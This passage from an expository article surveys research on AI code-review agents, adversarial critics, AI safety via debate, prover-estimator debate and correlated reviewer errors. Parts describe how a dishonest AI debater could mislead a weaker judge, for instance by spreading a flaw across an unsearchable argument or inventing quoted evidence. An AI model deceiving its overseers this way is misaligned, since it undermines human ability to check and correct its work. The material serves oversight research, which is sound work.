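However, the fuller prompt did little for Claude Opus 5. Yang and colleagues tested the multi-agent arrangements only on GPT-5.6 Sol, so we don't know whether a second agent would have helped Opus 5 more.

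The comparison also ignores false alarms, so a second agent that removed half of them and kept every real bug would score no better. The second agent in this test doesn't seem to have done that, because the average number of findings per review rose from 3.6 to 4.2 on changes with escaped bugs.

Li and colleagues tried to measure the quality of all the comments in a review, using language models as judges. On 328 Java changes, they compared Hydra Reviewer, in which 18 agents each look at one aspect of quality, with a single agent whose prompt covers all 18. The judges rated 48.6% of Hydra's reviews as fully accurate, compared with 55.8% of the single agent's. Hydra used about 47,000 tokens per change, while the single agent used about 1,600.

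The result was less clear for a second pair of systems, which could use tools. The judges rated 74.9% of the multi-agent system's reviews as fully accurate, compared with 63.6% for the single agent. But the single agent asked for a specific change to the code in 97.8% of its reviews, compared with 79.6% for the multi-agent system. All four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

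*Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026) compares four specialised agents with a single agent at finding memory errors in 31 incomplete pieces of Rust code. The agents had to write the missing code around each piece so that a symbolic execution tool, which explores many possible inputs at once, could run it. The four agents detected errors in 83.9% of the pieces and the single agent in 51.6%. Much of the gain probably came from getting the code to run, since the four agents' code compiled 90% of the time and the single agent's only 58%. The sample is small, but dividing the work may be more useful when a program checks the result than when another agent only comments on it.

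A more elaborate system can also find fewer bugs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities when run in a general coding tool. When run in OpenAI's dedicated security reviewer, it found 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much.

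Anthropic's security system had the opposite effect. It raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost, and found six vulnerabilities that every agent in the general tools had missed. But the six reports that identified them each listed more than a dozen findings. The study didn't measure how many of those findings were false, so some of the gain may come from reporting more problems.

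### Critics that cut too much

In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), one model wrote technical documents and code, and two others reviewed them under openly hostile instructions. The prompts called one reviewer a "devil's advocate" and the other a "proposal destroyer". When the writing model rejected a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that made it decided the dispute. The writing model won 58% of the 212 disputes, the reviewer won 15%, and the rest ended in a compromise.

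The researchers repeated each of five tasks five times. Two rounds of hostile review raised average quality by 10.1% in one model's scores, at seven times the cost. In a second model's scores, the rise was only 2.7% and not statistically significant. Neither model was an independent scorer, since one had written the documents and the other had reviewed them.

The effect also depended on the task. The first scorer rated security audits 27.6% better and code 20.8% better, but requirements analyses 7.5% worse. The completeness score for these analyses fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The devil's advocate had suggested cutting parts that the requirements called for, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis, and the documents got shorter with each revision. Telling that reviewer to look for missing requirements only partly fixed the problem.

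Zhou and colleagues conclude that hostile reviewers are good at removing what a document doesn't need and bad at noticing what it lacks. Their set-up may have made this worse, because each reviewer saw at most 3,000 characters of a proposal and might not have known what the rest contained. A code critic with the same tendency could recommend deleting a check because it rarely does anything. It could also overlook missing checks, as human reviewers already tend to do.

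Of the systems described so far in this section, only Adversarial Review and TriAdReview had an agent whose job was to attack another agent's work. In the CRBugBench test, the extra agents were used to improve a review, merge several reviews or divide up the work, and Li and colleagues' agents were specialists. Those results are good evidence against adding agents just to have more of them, but we can learn little from them about adversarial critics. We also can't tell from the two adversarial studies how much the adversarial role contributed, because neither included a second agent with neutral instructions and the same number of rounds.

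### Settling a dispute by running the code

Even agents told to disprove a finding can all be wrong about it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for bugs in security libraries, compilers and other software. Early in the search, ten agents unanimously but wrongly confirmed a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the program responded to each.

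When an altered message passed the program's first check, the program would recover a wrong key, not the real one as the agents had assumed. The wrong key would fail a later check, so the attacker would see the same response as before. Another agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses were identical, so the flaw did not exist.

Agarwal's agents also unanimously rejected a real bug in the colour-management library lcms2. Triggering it appeared to require a 174-megabyte file, which seemed impractical for an attacker. Another agent, assigned to search for other ways to trigger the bug, found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The bug is now a publicly recorded vulnerability.

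After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Over the whole search, the agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected bugs. Nobody knows how many of the rejected bugs were real, and the one in lcms2 was recovered only because a person decided to keep it. Agarwal also changed the method during the search and never tested it with individual parts removed, so the project doesn't show how much the adversarial agents contributed.

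A test can settle many disputes that argument can't. A reviewer and critic could argue for five rounds about whether ChatGPT's "/safedir" check was strict enough, but if the critic can use the function to open a file in "/safedir2", the check isn't strict enough. That result doesn't depend on how confident either agent sounded, so this kind of evidence protects against the false consensus in Qiu and Gill's second example.

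*AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that tries to verify any bug report. Its agents first check the facts in the report, then write and run a proof of concept, a small test that should trigger the bug. Finally, they run the test again independently to catch mistakes and cheating. The system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as general coding agents did. It confirmed 121 new bugs from more than 2,000 unreliable reports, and developers have so far accepted 108 of those bugs.

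#### What makes a test convincing

A failing test doesn't always prove that the code is wrong, because the test may have a bug or fail for an unrelated reason. In Agarwal's project, a test seemed to show that the library wolfSSL leaked secret information, but the test had only detected its own calculation. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests from bug reports. The system therefore has a model check whether each failure matches the reported problem before it accepts the test.

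A stricter check is to run the same test on several versions of the code. For most of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, the researchers ran an attack on the code before the faulty change, after it and after the later repair. They counted the attack as proof only if it worked on the second version alone. *Echo* (2026) describes a simpler rule for tests of reported bugs, which must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. No language model takes part in this final check, so a persuasive argument can't affect it.

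A critic reviewing a new pull request has no repaired version, but it can still run the test on the code before and after the change. If the test passes before and fails after, the change has probably broken something. This works less well for new features, because their tests will fail on the old code anyway.

#### What a passing test leaves open

A passing test is much weaker evidence than a failing one, because it shows only that the code works in the case it covers. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reports that when generated tests were used to judge coding agents' patches, rejecting a patch that failed a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. A critic whose one attack finds no bug therefore has little reason to approve the change.

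Easy tests may also do little to stop a reviewer from rejecting correct programs. Farrag showed AI reviewers the results of running each program on the examples in its requirement. This reduced the share of correct programs they rejected by only 1.5 percentage points. The examples probably covered ordinary cases, whereas the reviewers' objections were often about unusual ones.

Running the code also can't show whether a bug is worth fixing. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), coding agents searched 20 open-source projects for bugs, and fewer than 9% of their findings matched bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A panel of models then tried to demonstrate a sample of the other findings on realistic input, and confirmed 84% of that sample as real bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would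 remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some of these bugs may matter more than maintainers realise, but a critic that reported every bug it could demonstrate would still give maintainers a lot of work they don't consider urgent.

Other disputes are hard to settle by running anything. A fault may appear only when two operations overlap, or only on hardware the critic doesn't have. In SecPRBench, 48 of the 265 cases needed a human decision, some because the fault depended on timing or the old software could no longer be fully run. An access rule may also do exactly what its author intended and still be a bad idea. In such disputes, the reviewer and the critic can offer only arguments, and someone has to decide which is right.

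## Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to evaluate unaided. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know less than either model, decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims.

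The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because lies would usually lose. Irving and colleagues leave the question of where the claim holds to experiments.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Suppose two models disagree about whether a function has an overflow bug. The function reserves memory for records of 16 bytes each and stores the total size as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. Larger totals start again from zero.

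The first model says the function is safe. The second replies that a file with 268,435,457 records would need 4,294,967,312 bytes. That total would wrap around to 16, so the program would reserve space for one record and write far beyond it. The first model answers that line 40 rejects any file with more than a million records. The second says that line 40 only logs a warning. The judge can settle this point by reading line 40, without understanding the rest of the program.

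A debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument. The opponent attacks wherever the case looks weakest, so a case that survives is probably sound elsewhere too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't judge a professional's move but can count the score after two strong players finish the game.

The narrowing can also follow a fixed procedure. If the models disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, the first gives the value halfway through and the second picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this on that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however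 long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the overflow example, the judge has to see line 40 itself rather than a debater's version of it.

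"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A person or another model judged the debate without seeing the story.

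The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the consultants more persuasive. This supports the original claim, because greater skill at arguing favored the truthful side only when there was an opponent.

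The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could have invented a version of the story in which its answer was right. A judge of code would similarly need files and test results directly from the project.

The experiment is still a poor model of code review. The researchers hid the story from the judges, so the debaters could help just by quoting the relevant passage. Code reviewers can usually open the file, and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested often missed bugs in files they had read.

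### Judges who could see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In the only coding task, the judge had to choose which of two Python solutions to a school maths problem gave the right answer, so the study did not test finding bugs in existing software.

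Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. However, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Against the harder baseline of a judge who answered alone, debate brought little or no benefit on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, including the coding task. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and both the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which also served as the debaters, did better alone.

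To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a reasoning error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge hadn't used that information. In code review, this would be like a team merging a change even though a critic had found the bug in it.

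Kenton and colleagues also tested models arguing for the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges believed a consultant arguing alone about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

#### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment closer to code review. One model wrote a program for a competitive programming problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the program and said whether it was correct. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the program was correct. The critic could agree with the first model. In the comparison, the first model defended its program without a critic.

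The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about coloured grids. They scored judges by averaging the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect answers.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
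| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |

Only one of the three pairings on code gained from a critic, and its gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, but not in the other two. The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish a reliable rule.

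The second condition matters to anyone who adds a critic to a review. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of a sample of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16–31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the two sides had said. The critic had replaced some of the judge's own checking, even though it was no better at the task.

Where the critic did help, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same.

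The rounds after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from three rounds over one. In theory, debate works because repeated challenges narrow a dispute, but in these experiments a single critique did as well. However, none of these models had been trained to win debates, and trained debaters might make better use of the later rounds.

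### Debaters who must disagree

In many debate experiments, the second model isn't allowed to agree with the first. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, where two different models had to take opposite sides before a judge. The task was to find errors in models' answers, not in code. In four of the six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model alone on F2, a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall.

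In the first three pairs of models that Chen and colleagues examined, recall fell sharply under debate, so the judge was missing errors that a single model would have caught. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims to win. The researchers then told debaters to supply missing evidence and to concede their opponent's correct points. Of the methods they compared, only this one did better on average than the stronger model alone.

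Other researchers have reported similar problems. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), an agent that had to oppose the first answer gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debate methods on text and image tasks and found that cooperative methods consistently did better than adversarial ones.

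These results add to the case for letting an adversarial critic say that the code is fine. Elasky and colleagues' critic had that option and rarely led judges to reject correct programs.

### Discussion among equals

The term "multi-agent debate" often refers to a different setup, in which several models of equal standing answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the group usually takes the majority answer. No agent has to defend a side, and the agents tend to converge, which creates the same risk of false consensus as Qiu and Gill's reviewer-critic loop.

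Taking a vote among several models can improve accuracy even if they never see each other's answers. To show that discussion helps, researchers therefore need to compare it with a vote that uses about the same amount of compute.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare several debate methods with simpler ones on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about medicine and reasoning. Debate did not reliably beat taking the most common of several independent answers, and some of the simpler methods also cost less. In one debate method, a "devil" agent had to contradict the first agent, and the final answers were worse than the first agent's initial ones. Tuning improved some debate methods a lot, especially when it adjusted how readily the agents agreed, but the best settings varied between tasks.

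Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate methods, each using about six model calls per question, with a single call that told the model to think step by step. Two of their tests involved writing short programs. No debate method was significantly better than the single call in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. With GPT-4o-mini, the single call solved 62% of the problems in one programming test, while the debate methods solved 46–59%. In the other programming test, one debate method solved 86% and the single call 78%, but the other four methods solved only 63–74%. Where voting was possible, it usually did better than the single call. All five debate methods improved when the agents ran on a mixture of models.

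Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, and the researchers compared a vote on the copies' first answers with the result after discussion. For one small Qwen model, average accuracy was 72% for a single copy, 74% for the best form of debate and 77% for a vote. For a small Llama model, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The vote also took less computation, since it needed no further rounds.

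Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in the correct answer, as if it had three pieces of evidence for that answer and two for the only alternative. It reads a second agent's answer, which also has a 60% chance of being correct, and counts it as one more piece of evidence. Its confidence in the correct answer then rises to 4/6 or falls to 3/6. On average, it becomes

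0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

Discussion therefore leaves the agent's expected confidence unchanged. Voting does better because it combines the answers. If five such agents make independent mistakes, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The calculation assumes that correct answers are no more convincing than wrong ones. That is less likely to hold for code, where an agent that is right about a bug can often show a failing test. Voting also has a serious weakness in code review, because if only one of five reviewers notices a missing access check, a majority vote discards the finding. A vote would also have upheld the false OpenSSL flaw in Agarwal's search.

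### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater may be able to win by spreading a flaw across an argument too large to search, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large number, the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose.

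A model could defend a large pull request similarly, by splitting its case into hundreds of claims about individual functions. A critic might have good reason to think the whole change is unsafe but be unable to say which claim is wrong. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters in an earlier experiment arrived at this kind of argument without anyone planning it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

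#### The prover and the estimator

In the 2025 protocol, one debater, the prover, divides its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until a person can check what remains. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, but only if it named the right direction.

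The estimator therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about 1 point, and the prover gains almost nothing.

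Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete successfully against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level, so each level can have only a few claims.

To be sure of winning, an honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. Stability requires that if each claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fixed number. The protocol may reject a correct argument that isn't stable enough.

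The stability requirement could be a problem for security arguments. If a program is safe only when ten separate checks all work, a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 10% doubt about the whole, so *ρ* is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With *ρ* = 10 and *d* = 3, the payoff is 1/10,000, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in human judgements. Overlapping evidence makes an argument more stable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' pull-request example, the prover supplies enough tests that the case doesn't depend on any one of them.

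The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which came from how stability was defined. The result is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish how well language models would play either part.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments score only the judge's verdict, so a judge can get credit for rejecting a faulty program because of an invented bug. Mahmud warned about the same problem in tests of reviewers. Training critics on such verdicts could reward them for false accusations against programs that happen to have other bugs. To rule this out, researchers need to know the specific errors in both the programs and the arguments.

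*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Its coding part, Python650, has about 1,300 arguments for and against the correctness of short Python programs. Human experts checked the arguments and described any flaws.

The best model tested was almost perfect at judging whether a program was correct (F1 of 0.98) and nearly as good at judging whether an argument had reached the right verdict on a program (F1 of 0.97). When an argument was flawed, however, the best model identified the flaw only 77% of the time. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, where the best model identified the mistake 40% of the time and human experts 26%.

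Some of these apparent failures may be disagreements about how to describe an error, because the experts often disagreed with each other and a language model did the scoring. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the gap shows that a judge's accuracy on verdicts can greatly overstate its ability to tell a real bug report from a false one.

The evidence for debate is much stronger for answering questions than for finding bugs. Judges answered questions far better when debaters could show them verified passages from a text the judges couldn't see. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, a critic helped one judge out of three to recognise incorrect programs, but the researchers didn't score whether the judge could name the bug. The programs were also solutions to self-contained problems, not changes to a large project.

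A better test would use real pull requests, some with known bugs and some that experts had checked carefully. One judge would see only the code, another would also see a single critique, and a third would see a full debate. Researchers would count the real bugs each judge identified and the false ones it accepted. Until full debate does better than a single critique in such a test, a team has more reason to use one good critique and have the judge check it against the code.

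## Why reviewers miss the same bugs

A judge can only weigh a bug that somebody has reported. If the reviewer and the critic both overlook it, a debate between them won't reveal it. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on which bugs it misses as well as how many.

If two reviewers each miss half of the bugs in a project, they will usually both miss more than a quarter of them, because the bugs one reviewer misses are usually harder than average for the other to find. This is true of both people and AI models. Multiplying the two miss rates to get a quarter is correct only if the bugs the first reviewer missed are no harder than average for the second.

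### Why separate reviews are not independent

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions together. If two versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand cases, both fail on the same case only once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart is not enough to ensure that the versions fail independently.

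Their reasoning carries over to reviewers. Let m(x) be the probability that a certain kind of reviewer misses bug x. The reviewer might be a developer picked at random from a team, or one run of a particular model with a particular prompt. If two such reviewers work separately, they both miss bug x with probability m(x) × m(x). Averaged over all bugs, the probability that both miss is

E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m).

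E[m] is the average miss rate, and Var(m) is the variance, which measures how much the miss rate differs from bug to bug. Multiplying the two reviewers' rates gives only the first term, (E[m])². Since a variance can't be negative, the chance that two similar reviewers both miss a bug is never lower than this product, and it equals the product only if every bug is equally hard to find.

Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any bug in the easy half and a 90% chance of missing any bug in the hard half. Each reviewer then misses 50% of all bugs on average. Two reviewers working independently both miss an easy bug 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time, so together they miss 41% of all bugs. If every bug were equally hard to find, they would miss 25%. The difference of 16 percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across bugs.

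This happens because a miss by the first reviewer is evidence that the bug is hard. In the example, 90% of the bugs that the first reviewer misses are hard, so the second reviewer misses 82% of the bugs that the first one missed. Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps only slowly. Five of them together would miss about 30% of all the bugs, while five independent reviewers with the same individual miss rate would miss only 3%.

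The error from assuming independence can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a typical version of a program fails on 0.58% of uses. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on about 0.003% of uses. In the example they fail together on 0.37%, around 110 times as often, because the failures are concentrated on a few unusual inputs.

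The calculation assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other. A critic who reads the first review might concentrate on the code it discusses, and so miss the same bugs even more often. The critic might also notice what the review leaves out.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of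 a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. At these failure rates, we would expect that on about 126 tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In general, the shared faults were more obscure than the faults found in only one program, which included ordinary slips such as a wrong array index.

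This experiment was about writing code, but it has a fairly direct implication for review. A reviewer who would also have compared the cosines has no reason to object when a colleague does. Coming from a different university didn't protect against shared mistakes, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't protect against them either, as the programmer who had done the most work on real-time systems made several mistakes that others also made.

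Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same data showed a large benefit from using multiple versions, although people have often cited the result as a reason not to. Three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios were less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, a second reviewer can still help when reviewers' misses are correlated, but less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

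### Reviewers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written in deliberately different ways. The teams might have to use different programming languages, for example, or different methods of testing. For reviewers, this means replacing the single function m(x) with one for each kind, A and B. The probability that both miss a random bug becomes

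E[m_A × m_B] = E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B).

The covariance is positive if the bugs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose a critic has exactly the opposite weaknesses to the reviewer in the earlier example. It misses 90% of the bugs that the reviewer finds easy and 10% of those that the reviewer finds hard. On its own, the critic misses half of all bugs, just as the reviewer does. But together they miss only 9% of each kind (0.1 × 0.9), compared with 41% of all bugs for two similar reviewers.

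Such a perfect match is unlikely. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for real programs. They note that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and that the only negative example came from a rather contrived experiment.

However, a critic doesn't need opposite weaknesses to be useful. For every bug, (m_A − m_B)² is at least zero. Expanding this and averaging over all bugs gives

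E[m_A × m_B] ≤ (E[m_A²] + E[m_B²]) / 2.

A mixed pair therefore never misses more bugs than the average of a pair of As and a pair of Bs. If those two pairs are equally good, the mixed pair misses fewer bugs than either, unless each bug is as hard for A as it is for B. But if A is much better than B, replacing one of two As with a B just because it is different can make the pair worse. If A has a 20% chance of missing each bug and B has a 60% chance, two As miss 4% of the bugs and a mixed pair misses 12%.

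#### Reading code and running it

An experiment on railway signalling software shows how much combining different fault-finding methods can help in practice. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used it to apply the models of joint failure to the search for faults in a single program. One group of students learned to check the code by reading it, and another learned to test what the program did. Both groups examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from mistakes seen at real contractors. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

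Littlewood and colleagues calculated the results for pairs from the share of people who missed each fault.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One check and one test, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Testing was the weaker method in both programs, but one check and one test found more faults than two checks. In Program 2, the covariance was negative, so the mixed pair found more faults than independence would predict. In that program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

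Much of the contrast came from faults involving the labels that engineers give to parts of a train's route. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. The best combination of checks and tests therefore depends on which faults a program is likely to have. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that if half the faults concerned route labels, two tests would do very slightly better than one test and one check.

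These results come from students and 16 planted faults, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other projects, but they still support having a critic run the code as well as read it. Most of the AI agents in Yang and colleagues' tests rarely ran any code, and adding a second agent that also mostly reads may help less than having one agent run tests.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that the same formulas hold if each fault counts in proportion to how often it makes the program fail. A team worried about serious harm could weight bugs by severity instead, because two reviewers who complement each other on most bugs may both be poor at finding the most severe ones.

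### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Many teams use models from different companies, hoping the models will have different weaknesses. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from tasks other than code review, and much of it is discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

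Models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this also holds for code, the bugs that today's best reviewers miss may overlap more than those missed by the weaker models of a few years ago.

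Some of the models also served as judges, marking other models' answers right if they matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. An AI reviewer may similarly approve code containing a mistake it would have made itself. Shared errors can also cause false alarms, since two models that misunderstand a function in the same way may report the same nonexistent bug.

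#### The effective number of votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people who had already judged the same pair.

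The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics. Suppose *n* judges make equally variable errors, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the judges' average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single judge. For *k* independent judges, it would be 1/*k* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

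The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. A team whose nine AI reviewers all approve a change should therefore be much less confident than if the reviewers were independent.

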